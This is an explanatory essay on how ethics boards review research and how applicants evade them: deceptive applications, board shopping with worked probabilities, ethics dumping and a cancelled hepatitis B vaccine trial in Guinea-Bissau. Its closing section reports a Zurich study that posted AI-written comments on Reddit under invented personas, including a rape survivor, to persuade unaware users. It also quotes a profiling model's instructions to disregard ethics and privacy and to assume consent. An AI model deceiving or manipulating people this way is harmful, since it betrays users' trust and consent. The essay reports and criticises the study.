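Researchers looked for visible signs of this kind in about 34,400 industry trials and found 204 that resembled seeding trials, or 0.59 percent, according to Medical Design Development's *Clinical Trials That Are Actually Marketing Ploys Targeting Doctors*. The share ranged from 0.15 percent in osteoarthritis to 0.98 percent in rheumatoid arthritis. The true figure may well be higher, because such a search catches only trials whose designs look suspicious, though some of those it catches may be innocent. *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* questions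 whether such trials form a clear category at all. Nearly every company trial serves some marketing purpose, and commercial aims can influence the choice of comparison drug or how a company reports its results, even when the trial also produces useful data.

### How often applicants shade the truth

Drug companies have unusually large sums at stake, but individual researchers also shape what they tell boards. In *More Than Cheating*, Spellecy and May (2012) write that surveys of clinical researchers show "common deception ranging from omitting information to outright lying". One survey they discuss, "Scientists Behaving Badly" (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, *Nature*, 2005), drew answers from 3,247 scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. In the previous three years, 7.6 percent said they had got round what the survey called minor aspects of the requirements for research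 on people, but only 0.3 percent said they had ignored major ones.

The survey gives only a loose idea of how often applicants deceive boards. Many of the scientists presumably did no research on people and had no such rules to break, so the rate among applicants was probably higher. People may also under-report their own misconduct, even anonymously. On the other hand, a researcher could get round a minor requirement without misleading a board, for example by recruiting a few more people than the protocol allowed. The survey also doesn't measure how often applicants choose words for effect, which most of them would not consider misconduct.

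Gerald Koocher and Patricia Keith-Spiegel collected more specific accounts by posting an anonymous questionnaire to more than 1,000 researchers. Koocher said between 400 and 600 replied, and their candour surprised him. Some had filled their protocols with boring detail and left out the controversial parts, according to *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006). One routinely began collecting data before approval because she found reviews too slow. Another lost two appeals against a refusal, then submitted for publication a paper that used invented data and said its procedures had followed the board's instructions. These accounts don't show how common such practices are.

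Padding a protocol with dull detail is a particularly clever way to hide an omission. The detail makes the protocol look thorough and takes up attention that might have led a board member to notice what was missing. A board that rewards long applications will encourage this tactic.

### Whether unfair reviews encourage deceit

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argue in *The IRB paradox* (2005) that overzealous boards are partly responsible when researchers deceive them. Researchers who feel unjustly treated may respond with deception that boards "will rarely detect". In an interview, Koocher said that a few applicants are arrogant, but most get angry because a board is slow, gives ambiguous feedback or objects without a clear reason.

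Spellecy and May take the argument further, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to say that people cannot follow rules that nobody can state clearly. For instance, federal rules require "additional safeguards" for adults with impaired decision-making without saying what those are, and boards disagree about which safeguards are enough. Widespread evasion might then mean that the people the system governs do not see it as legitimate. Spellecy and May do not excuse cheating, but they want boards to see their job as helping ethical research to happen, and to presume that a consent form is adequate unless the board can give a reason for changing it.

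The argument probably explains some of the small deceptions. A researcher who expects a pointless six-week dispute over one survey question has a motive to describe that question vaguely. But the evidence comes largely from researchers' own explanations, and a researcher who has misled a board has a motive to blame it. The argument also explains little about STEPS. Parke-Davis stood to gain from keeping quiet whether or not it felt insulted, and a friendlier board would have been easier to mislead.

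Fair treatment matters most for applicants who have a good case but doubt that anyone will listen. Koocher once wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, with their permission, "Do you ever worry about dying?" A doctor on the board said that nobody could ask children such things, and other members began to have doubts. The researchers replied that hundreds of young people elsewhere had answered the same question without ill effects, and the board let them go ahead. If the board had been known for ignoring such evidence, the next researcher might have described the question only as part of a "standard mood questionnaire".

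Helping applicants also has a risk, as the Johns Hopkins letter shows. A board that suggests a better way to describe a benefit may change only its own verdict, whereas suggesting an extra safety test changes what will happen to the subjects. To check which kind of advice it is giving, a board can ask whether the researchers would do anything differently after accepting it.

### Asking for what is missing

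Sox and Rennie propose that boards routinely ask sponsors, "Is this a seeding trial?" They do not expect an honest yes, but a sponsor that wanted to hide its marketing plans would have to lie to a body with legal backing instead of just keeping quiet. A lie is riskier for the applicant than an omission and easier to prove, since employees' e-mails could expose it in a later lawsuit.

Its weakness is that motives are mixed. Merck maintained that ADVANTAGE had a scientific purpose as well as a commercial one, and many of its employees may have believed this, so they could have answered "no" in good conscience. Sox and Rennie also wonder whether boards should ask about intent. Perhaps a trial that addresses an important open question is worth joining even if the sponsor mainly wants to sell more pills. If so, a board should ask whether the trial's question is already settled, which its members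 are equipped to find out.

That would have been enough to stop STEPS on scientific grounds, and one board did so. It would not have revealed the sales representatives in the consulting room. Patients might also reasonably accept a risk for the sake of medical knowledge but refuse the same risk for a marketing campaign, so the purpose matters to their consent even when the design is sound.

Boards could uncover much of this by asking factual questions, such as who will collect the data, which department they work for, what the company will record about the doctors, and whether anyone besides the medical staff will be present at appointments. A sponsor can always give a respectable account of its purpose, but Parke-Davis could not have answered these questions truthfully without describing the marketing operation.

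## Choosing which board decides

An applicant can also influence the decision by choosing which board makes it. Board shopping means seeking out a board likely to approve a study, or taking a refused study to a new board without mentioning the refusal. This works because boards disagree. When 12 English committees reviewed the same trial on feeding premature babies, nine approved it and three refused. If the researchers had first been refused by one of those three and then picked one of the other 11 at random, they would have had a 9 in 11 chance of approval.

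### The American dispute, 1998–2006

In June 1998 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, who audits the department, reported having "heard of a few situations" in which applicants who disliked one board's review had switched to another board without telling it about the first. The Inspector General objected to the second board deciding without knowing the first board's concerns, but not to second opinions themselves. The report recommended requiring applicants to tell a board about any earlier review, which the Inspector General thought would matter most for applicants who used independent boards.

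In March 2002 the FDA asked the public whether it should require applicants to tell boards about earlier reviews. Its notice raised several practical difficulties. A refusal is clearly unfavourable, but applicants might also have to declare a demand for major changes or an approval with conditions. If two hospitals use the same protocol and one hospital's board refuses it, a researcher at the other who learns of the refusal might have to report it. Boards generally did not have to record why they approved a study, so a duty to share reasons would mean more work. The FDA also asked how it would detect violations, since applicants would report earlier reviews only to boards.

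The notice discusses what a second board would do with the information. A member of the first board might know of animal studies showing that a drug is more dangerous than the consent form states, and the second board might have no one who knows this. On the other hand, the second board might copy a famous hospital's verdict, even if that verdict was wrong.

The FDA received 55 comments, several of which appear in Relias Media's *Under scrutiny*. Robert Nelson, who chaired the board at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, thought board shopping "may be widespread". His board had recently rejected two protocols, partly because of an invasive measurement on young children. One sponsor never answered the board's concerns. The other study was running at several other hospitals, and Nelson had no assurance that their boards had heard of the objections. These cases don't prove board shopping,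 because the sponsor of a large trial would have applied to many hospitals anyway.

Two executives at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline saw no need for a rule without evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. The American Society of Gene Therapy worried that if one hospital refused a study, another allowed it, and a patient was harmed, the refusal might be used in court against the hospital that allowed the study. This risk could make boards too cautious, but it could also make them read the first board's objections carefully.

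Stacey Berg, who chaired the boards at Baylor College of Medicine, argued that a board gains nothing from learning that another board has approved a protocol, because it must review every protocol in full anyway. Her argument is weaker for refusals. The English committees that reviewed the herbal medicine trial mostly raised different issues, so most of them would probably have learned something new from another committee's objections.

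The FDA dropped the idea in January 2006. According to its withdrawal notice, most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many feared extra work and delay. OHRP had no reason to think board shopping happened regularly in HHS-funded research. The FDA concluded that board shopping "either does not occur or does not present a problem" big enough to justify a rule.

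### How much the lack of reports proves

A lack of reports is good evidence only if somebody would probably have noticed the practice and reported it. Few people could have noticed it. The second board does not know about the first. The first board may see only that an applicant has stopped replying, which also happens when a company abandons a drug. The applicant knows but has no reason to tell the FDA.

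Suppose someone starts out thinking board shopping is as likely to be common as rare. If it is rare, there might be a 95 percent chance that most commenters report no first-hand knowledge of it. If it is common but hidden, that chance might still be 80 percent. After reading the comments, this person should lower the probability that it is common from 50 percent to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts that board shopping is hard to see will get a similarly small change.

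The FDA could have learned more by tracing what happened to a sample of protocols that boards had refused or applicants had withdrawn after criticism. This would often have been feasible, because researchers in drug trials already name their board on a form that the sponsor collects.

Boards refuse few studies, so few applicants have a refusal to hide, which gave the FDA one good reason to doubt that the problem was large. But the refused studies are the most likely to be dangerous, so the important figure is how many of them found another board. Two years after the FDA's decision, when GAO's investigators took their fake surgical gel to three boards, no general rule required them to tell any board what the others had said.

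### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each board independently approves a certain bad plan with probability p, all n boards refuse it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one approves it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 10 percent, a single attempt succeeds one time in ten, and five attempts succeed 41 percent of the time.

The effect of this on the quality of approved research depends on how many plans are bad to begin with. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 plans are bad, and that boards approve 95 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones. After each refusal, the applicant tries another board that doesn't know about the refusal, up to the permitted number of attempts.

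| Boards an applicant may try | Good plans approved, of 800 | Bad plans approved, of 200 | Bad plans as a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 798 | 38 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 800 | 54 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 800 | 82 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 800 | 130 | 14.0% |

A second attempt wins approval for 38 of the 40 good plans that the first board wrongly refused, but also for 18 more bad ones. The next eight attempts win approval for the last two good plans and another 92 bad ones. Whether to allow a second attempt depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal, but a tenth is hard to justify.

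Real boards do not make independent mistakes, because some bad plans alarm every board and others look fine to all of them. If all boards agreed about every plan, further attempts would change nothing, and bad plans would remain at 2.6 percent of approvals. More realistically, suppose that half of the bad plans have a flaw that no board misses, and that boards approve the other half 20 percent of the time. The first attempt still succeeds for 10 percent of bad plans, but five attempts succeed for 34 percent instead of 41, and bad plans make up 7.8 percent of approvals. Agreement between boards therefore limits what an applicant can gain by applying to several, but it does not stop a plan that fools every board, which needs only one application.

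A board with a reputation for leniency changes the result more. Suppose nine of ten boards approve 5 percent of bad plans and the tenth approves 55 percent. The average is still 10 percent, so if an official assigned plans at random, bad ones would again make up 2.6 percent of approvals. But if everyone with a bad plan knew to apply to the tenth board, it would approve 110 of the 200, and their share of approvals would rise to 12.6 percent. That is higher than the share after five blind attempts, even though each applicant applies only once. The FDA's proposal would not have helped, because none of these applicants would have had an earlier review to declare.

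### When the applicant pays the board

Applicants have the most freedom to choose when they use independent boards, which reviewed nearly half of US research on investigational drugs by 2021. A company that pays one such board can take its next trial to another. This can lower standards even if every board member votes honestly, because if sponsors tend to leave boards that ask awkward questions, the boards that ask fewer will grow.

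Independent boards have a reasonable defence. They can charge the same fee whether they approve or refuse a study, so refusing one need not lose them money. A large board also has many clients and can afford to lose one. Scandal is bad for business too, and Coast closed soon after it approved GAO's fake device. University boards have conflicts of interest as well, since the university wants the grant and the members have to keep working with the applicant. All three boards in GAO's test were independent, and two of them rejected the protocol.

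A flat fee only partly addresses the worry, because a board that refuses one study may still lose the applicant's next one. Fear of scandal deters only mistakes that are discovered, and most bad approvals probably are not. The point about universities is stronger, but a university researcher usually has to use the local board, while a company can compare several. The risk comes from letting the applicant both choose the board and pay it.

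An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence on this. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. A chimney's emissions are also far easier to recheck than a board's judgement that a risk is "reasonable".

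Slow or petty boards would probably lose business if sponsors could choose between boards, as supporters of choice such as the Institute for Progress can argue. But outsiders can't tell whether a sponsor left a board because it was slow or because it was strict, and GAO found that federal agencies had no validated measure of how well boards protect people. Until someone can measure that, boards will compete mainly on speed, price and convenience.

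### Assigning boards and declaring refusals

European countries give applicants less room to choose. Dove (2019), in *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*, traces this to a 2001 EU directive that required each member state to arrange a single ethics opinion for any drug trial, however many hospitals took part. When the UK put the directive into law in 2004, it extended the principle to all multi-site research in its health service, and one committee's opinion now holds for the whole country.

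Requiring a single opinion does not stop an applicant from picking a friendly committee or trying another after a refusal, so other rules deal with those problems. France has assigned committees by lot since late 2016, so sponsors there cannot choose a lenient one. UK applicants must state on the standard application form whether a committee has already rejected the same or a similar study and, if so, explain how they have dealt with the objections. Under the EU regulation that replaced the directive, a sponsor who resubmits a trial must identify the earlier application, point out the changes and explain how it has addressed unresolved issues. A UK applicant who thinks a refusal was wrong can appeal and have a different committee review the same application, which keeps most of the benefit of a second attempt without hiding the refusal.

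An applicant could still answer the question falsely, but a false answer on a form is easier to prove than an omission. It is also easier to catch in a country where one body coordinates the committees and keeps their records than in the United States, which has many separate boards. A second committee could reduce the risk of copying the first one's judgment by reaching a provisional view before reading its letter. The members would then use the letter mainly to find what they had missed.

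### One board for many sites

The United States has reduced the number of reviews but has not generally required applicants to declare earlier refusals. Under the Common Rule's single-board requirement, the federal funder names the board, or the lead institution proposes one and the funder accepts it. The applicant's side can therefore influence the choice but cannot make it alone. The requirement does not apply when another law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, or when the funder decides that a single board does not suit the study.

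Dove cites an analysis of public comments in which 60 percent of respondents opposed the plan. Critics worried about losing local knowledge and about who would be liable if something went wrong. Dove supports the change, arguing that repeated reviews caused delay and inconsistency without protecting subjects any better. In fieldwork in the UK, Dove found that committees worked in fairly uniform ways, but the trial on premature babies showed that uniform procedures do not guarantee uniform verdicts.

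The FDA (2022) proposed a similar requirement for the research it regulates. It estimated net savings of $87 million to $882 million a year, mostly because hospitals would no longer repeat one another's reviews. As of 2026 the rule is still only a proposal, so the sponsor of a privately funded drug trial can generally decide whether to use one board or several, and which ones.

Whether extra boards make research safer depends on the effect of their verdicts. Suppose five hospitals want to take part in a bad study, and boards make mistakes independently at the rates used above.

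- If each hospital's board decides for that hospital alone, the study goes ahead at half a hospital on average (5 × 0.10).
- If one board decides for all five, the average is the same, but nine times out of ten the study runs nowhere and one time in ten it runs everywhere.
- If all five boards must approve before anyone can start, the study has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting. But only 77 percent of good studies would get through.
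- If approval from any one board is enough for all five hospitals, and the applicant can keep trying, the study has a 41 percent chance of going ahead.

Another advantage of separate boards is that a refusal at one hospital could alert the others. This works only if someone tells them about the refusal, and the FDA decided in 2006 not to require that.

### Moving research to another country

An applicant can also choose a board by choosing a country. "Ethics dumping" means doing research in a poorer country when it would be unacceptable in the researchers' own. Some researchers do this deliberately, while others fail to notice that people with little access to medical care are in a weak position to say no. The local committee may have few specialists and find it hard to turn away a foreign project that brings money and jobs.

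Running a study abroad is not by itself evidence that researchers chose the country for its easier review. A malaria trial should be run where people get malaria, and sick people in poor countries lose out if nobody studies their diseases. International guidelines address the risk partly by asking for review in both the home and host countries, so that approval in the host country cannot override a refusal at home.

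Much of the argument is about what researchers owe to people who would otherwise get nothing. In 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe criticised trials in developing countries that gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo, although doctors already knew that zidovudine reduced transmission to babies. Defenders replied that these women would not have had the drug anyway, and that their countries needed to know whether a shorter, cheaper course worked. The same disagreement arose in 2025 over a vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau.

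### The hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau

The Bandim Health Project, a research group linked to the University of Southern Denmark, has worked in Guinea-Bissau since 1978. It studies whether vaccines affect health beyond preventing the disease they target. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth, but Guinea-Bissau gives the first dose at six weeks. The group wanted to enrol at least 14,500 newborns and give half an extra dose at birth. According to EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026), the main outcome was death, or a first hospital admission for infection, within 42 days.

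The national ethics committee approved the trial on 5 November 2025, according to the Bandim Health Project's revised protocol, *The effects of hepatitis B vaccination at birth on all-cause early-life morbidity* (2026). Three weeks later the military seized power, and a new health minister, Quinhin Nantote, took office on 29 November. In December the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced a $1.6 million grant for the trial, awarded without an open competition. The grant attracted attention at once because the CDC answers to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines.

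On 22 January 2026, after weeks of protest from doctors and ethicists, Nantote told reporters that the trial was "suspended or cancelled". Cullinan's *Suspended or Cancelled* (2026) reports that the minister first said the ethics committee had not yet met about the trial, and later that it "did not have the required technical resources" to approve it. In Africanews' *US-backed hepatitis B vaccine study halted in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), the first claim is that the six-member committee never met before the study was approved. According to the US broadcaster NPR, in WYSU's *A vaccine trial is called 'unethical' and a 'unique' opportunity* (2026), Nantote said that a local committee had approved the study but lacked the resources to do so properly.

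These accounts do not fit together well, and Nantote was not yet minister when the approval was issued. The approval number in the protocol suggests that somebody issued an approval, but not that the members had discussed the trial. The committee's minutes, if it kept any, would be better evidence than either side's statements. The difference matters because a committee that met without a suitable expert did review the study, though badly, while one that never met did not review it.

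The US health department at first insisted that the trial was going ahead, then acknowledged the pause a day after the minister's announcement. In February Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister ruled the trial out, according to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*.

The researchers nevertheless revised their plan, adding a placebo and tests of the mothers for hepatitis B and HIV. The national ethics committee approved the new version on 14 July. The Danish university's committee gave a positive assessment on 30 September, but the university had decided in April that such assessments were only advisory. The formal decision therefore fell to the dean of health sciences, who approved the study on 7 October.

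Six days later Nantote said that the ministry had not authorised the trial. The January suspension still held, and the minister reported learning from the media that the study might proceed, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026). On 19 October police searched the group's offices and seized hepatitis B vaccines, but said that the seizure alone did not mean anything was wrong with them. Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, the lead researcher, then said that the trial would not go ahead because it lacked government approval, although it had ethical approval in both countries. In early November news outlets reported that it had been cancelled. News Made Clear, a site that uses AI to write its articles, reports in *Guinea-Bissau rejects US-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* (2026) that the university says nobody had enrolled.

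### The case for the trial and the case against

The researchers set out their case in Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B vaccine at birth*. No baby would receive fewer vaccines because of the study, and half would receive one they would otherwise have missed. Nobody had tested the overall health effects of the birth dose in a large randomised trial, and two observational studies had raised questions about its effect on death rates in boys and girls. Guinea-Bissau planned to introduce the dose for everyone in 2027 or 2028, so researchers had a short period in which to compare the present policy with the future one. They also said they had designed the study themselves and that its funders had no influence over it.

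Critics objected that the birth dose is already proven to prevent 70 to 95 percent of transmission from mother to child. In Guinea-Bissau, 18.7 percent of people carry hepatitis B. If mothers were infected at that rate, about 1,350 of the 7,250 babies who had to wait for their first dose would have been born to infected mothers. Roughly 90 percent of babies infected at birth develop a chronic infection, and 15 to 25 percent of those eventually die of it, according to CIDRAP's *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say*. Most of these deaths come decades later, so a trial that counts deaths and hospital admissions in the first 42 days could detect the vaccine's side effects but would miss most of its benefit.

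Some critics also doubted that this team would interpret the results fairly. Henrik Støvring, a statistician at Aarhus University, and co-authors reviewed the team's earlier randomised trials and found that the team had systematically over-interpreted them. The team disputed this and asked the journal to retract the review.

The trial's defenders compared it with no trial. It would probably have prevented some infections, because thousands of babies would have received an extra dose. Critics compared it with giving every baby in the study the dose, which would have prevented infections that the trial allowed. Defenders of the partial repairs in the Baltimore lead paint study argued much as the trial's defenders did. WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* rejects this kind of argument, holding that a shortage of resources cannot justify withholding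 proven care in a study.

The first design had a serious fault, whichever side of that dispute is right. The researchers could have tested the mothers and vaccinated the babies most at risk, while still studying side effects in the others. WHO pointed this out in February, and the researchers' own revision shows that testing was feasible. Yet the national committee had approved the first design, which didn't include routine testing. The revised trial is harder to judge. Babies in Guinea-Bissau can also catch the virus from people other than their mothers, and by November officials were considering introducing the birth dose in early 2027, which would have left little time for the study.

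There is no good evidence that the researchers chose Guinea-Bissau for a lenient committee. They had worked there for decades, and after the suspension they returned to the same committee with a changed protocol, which is the opposite of board shopping. The choice of country still mattered because the trial needed a place where the birth dose was not yet routine. The BMJ's *Controversial African vaccine trial likened to Tuskegee is "cancelled"* reports that Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, accused the study of exploiting a shortage of vaccine. IBTimes UK's *We Are Not Guinea Pigs* quotes Magda Robalo, a former health minister of Guinea-Bissau, objecting to the use of its people for "anything that you cannot do in the Global North".

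Whether researchers could have done the trial in the Global North depends on the version of the design. Denmark and the UK give the birth dose only to babies whose mothers are known to be infected, according to The Southern African Times (2026), but the virus is much rarer there and health care is better. The first design did not include the testing of mothers that this policy relies on. One critic quoted in Inside Medicine's *A newly revised protocol of the CDC-funded Hepatitis B vaccine trial* said in January that no European board would pass it. A Danish committee later supported the study, but only after the researchers had added the tests.

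Neither committee stopped the trial. Africa CDC's checklist for trials on the continent calls for approval from the ethics committee, written authorisation from the medicines regulator and explicit clearance from the government. The ethics committee had approved both versions, but the government withheld clearance after outsiders read the leaked protocol and objected.

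## What happens after approval

The dispute in Guinea-Bissau took place before anyone had enrolled, while outsiders could still read the protocol and argue about it. Most approved studies go ahead with little attention. The board has approved a description of the study, and the researchers may depart from it because they run into trouble or have a new idea halfway through.

### How a board hears about a running study

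Boards and regulators have five main ways to notice a departure, and three of them depend on the researchers or the sponsor coming forward.

| Check | Where the information comes from | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The researcher asks permission for a change | The board |
| Continuing review | The researcher sends a progress report | The board |
| Adverse event report | The researcher notices a problem, and the researcher or sponsor judges it worth reporting | The sponsor, the board or the regulator |
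| Audit or inspection | An outsider reads patients' files and signed consent forms | The sponsor, the board or the regulator |
| Data monitoring committee | Outside experts compare the results of each treatment group | The sponsor, on the committee's advice |

In continuing review, a board re-examines a study it has already approved. Under the Common Rule, this happens at least once a year for most studies that needed a full board meeting, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. The researchers submit a progress report that covers matters such as how many people have joined, how many have dropped out and what has gone wrong. A researcher who has changed the study without telling the board can still write a report that matches the approved protocol.

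An adverse event is a medical problem that a subject has during a study, whatever the cause. In an American drug trial, the local researcher must tell the sponsor about serious adverse events immediately. If one is unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor has 15 days to tell the FDA and the other researchers, or seven days to tell the FDA if it was fatal or life-threatening. Researchers must also tell their boards about unexpected problems that put people at risk. At each stage, somebody with an interest in the study decides whether the drug could plausibly have caused the event.

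Even an honest report may mean little on its own. If a 70-year-old heart patient dies of a heart attack during a trial, the board cannot tell whether the drug was responsible, because such patients also die of heart attacks without it. In 2009 the FDA warned that boards were receiving large numbers of individual reports that nobody had analysed, and that these did little to protect anyone.

Auditors can check a researcher's claims for themselves. Sponsors employ monitors who compare the trial's data with patients' medical files, and a US board may send someone to watch researchers obtain consent. The FDA inspects trial sites and a small share of the boards.

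A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the research team who look at a trial's results while it is running. They can see which treatment each patient received, which the researchers usually cannot. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, for example, gave heart-attack survivors drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats, and many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. A doctor who treated a dozen of these patients could not have seen that more patients were dying on two of the drugs than on a placebo. The researchers stopped giving those two drugs in April 1989, after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the placebo.

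The committee still relies on researchers to record what happens to patients. Blinding makes the applicant's own data much more trustworthy, because a researcher who does not know who is getting the drug cannot bias the records in its favour.

Looking at the results early can also mislead a committee. If it tested the results five times at the usual 5 percent threshold, it would have about a 14 percent chance of finding a "significant" difference between two identical treatments. Committees therefore usually require much stronger evidence early on than at the end.

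These committees have less power than their reputation suggests. The sponsor normally appoints and pays the members and makes the final decision on whether to stop the trial, although ignoring their advice would be hard to defend later. The FDA's regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, so many trials have none.

### Comparing protocols with published trials

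The best evidence on how often trials depart from their approved plans is *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan et al., 2004). It compared the protocols that Danish committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995 with the articles later published. In 62 percent of the 102 published trials, the researchers had changed, dropped or added at least one primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment.

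Changing the primary outcome lets a researcher choose the most favorable result. Suppose a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, and the researcher can then report success by presenting that outcome as the main one. Chan's team found signs of such selection. For outcomes measuring benefit, the odds that researchers fully reported a result were 2.4 times as high if it was significant as if it was not. For outcomes measuring harm, they were 4.7 times as high.

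The team also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, although their protocols or articles showed that they had. Some may have forgotten, since years had passed, but a board that relied on asking them would still have learned little.

Chan and others re-examined the statistics in the Danish trials in 2008. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (2018) reports their results. Researchers had departed from the protocol without acknowledging it in the main analysis of 25 out of 42 trials, and in how they handled missing data in 39 out of 49. Such changes can alter the conclusion about a drug. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives the example of a team that planned to count every patient in their originally assigned group, but published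 an analysis of only those who followed the treatment plan. The published analysis would leave out anyone who stopped taking a drug because it made them ill.

A more recent study of the same kind found fewer changes. Van den Bogert and colleagues looked at drug trials that Dutch committees had reviewed in 2007, and the title of their 2017 paper gives the main result: *Primary endpoint discrepancies were found in one in ten clinical drug trials*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Danish sample was not limited to drug trials and the teams may have counted changes differently. Leading medical journals had also begun, in the time between the two groups of trials, to refuse to publish trials that researchers had not publicly registered before enrolling patients, according to *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols*. After that, a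 researcher who changed the main outcome risked being caught by any reader who looked up the registration.

Most of these changes did not alter what happened to the subjects, and some probably had good scientific reasons. They still matter to the ethics of a study, because the board accepted the risks partly for the knowledge it expected the study to produce. A Danish committee could have found the changes by comparing the published article with its own file, but few people do this. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) covers 20 studies of missing or selectively reported trial results, only two of which had followed trials from approval to the published outcomes.

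### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers in the Danish trials mainly changed what they reported, but a team at the University of Zurich changed what it did to people. The team wanted to know whether AI could change minds in a real argument. From November 2024 to March 2025, it posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Members did not know they were arguing with AI or taking part in an experiment.

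404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* put the total at more than 1,700 comments. Many were written in the voice of an invented person, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

The ethics commission of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political debate. In a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, a university spokesperson said the project involved chatbots in online forums, including Reddit's. The commission therefore seems to have known the general method.

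The commission called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have followed the last piece of advice without changing the experiment. They also told participants nothing until they had finished collecting data.

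The researchers were free to ignore the commission's advice. University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the commission's guidance for applicants, explains that Swiss law requires approval from a cantonal committee for research on human diseases and on how the body is built and works, but that the boundary is still unclear for much of the faculty's research. Under University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich*, the faculty's own commission examines a project if its leader applies, and then gives an opinion. It has no power to reject a study, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The experiment therefore went through ethics review but did not need the commission's approval. The researchers nevertheless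 told the forum's moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and quoted an approval number.

The moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the commission had authorised "values based arguments". During the experiment, the researchers switched to arguments tailored to each person, without consulting the commission first. To do this, they had a second AI model guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this model, which told it not to worry about ethics or privacy and falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

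The switch may not explain everything people objected to. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes planned instructions for the comments, which ruled out lying about facts but added, "you are allowed to make up a persona". Anyone who read that line beforehand could have asked which personas the researchers had in mind. The researchers also cited a rule that allows a group application before the details of each study are settled. If a board reviews a looser plan, researchers can do more later without clearly departing from it.

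In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, listed what a committee should have asked, including whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether the researchers could have answered the question another way, and whether they would tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission. Hurst said that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk, but a committee might not have foreseen it. If so, the commission needed to hear about the comments once they were written, and nobody was required to report them.

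Only the researchers checked every comment. They read each one before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, but they wanted the experiment to succeed, and they let the rape survivor's story through. Reddit removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules, without realising they belonged to an experiment. The moderators learned of the study in March 2025 only because the researchers told them, as a planned last step.

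The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, saying the study was important and the risks "minimal". On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the study. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. Within days the university said the researchers had decided not to publish, and promised an investigation. It also said the commission would review studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments. Reddit improved its tools for detecting such accounts, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

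The researchers argued that people who meet AI propaganda will not know what it is, so a realistic test had to keep its subjects unaware. This is a fair point about method, and laboratory experiments cannot fully address it. The moderators replied that OpenAI had done similar research using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. The harm also went beyond individual distress. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people.

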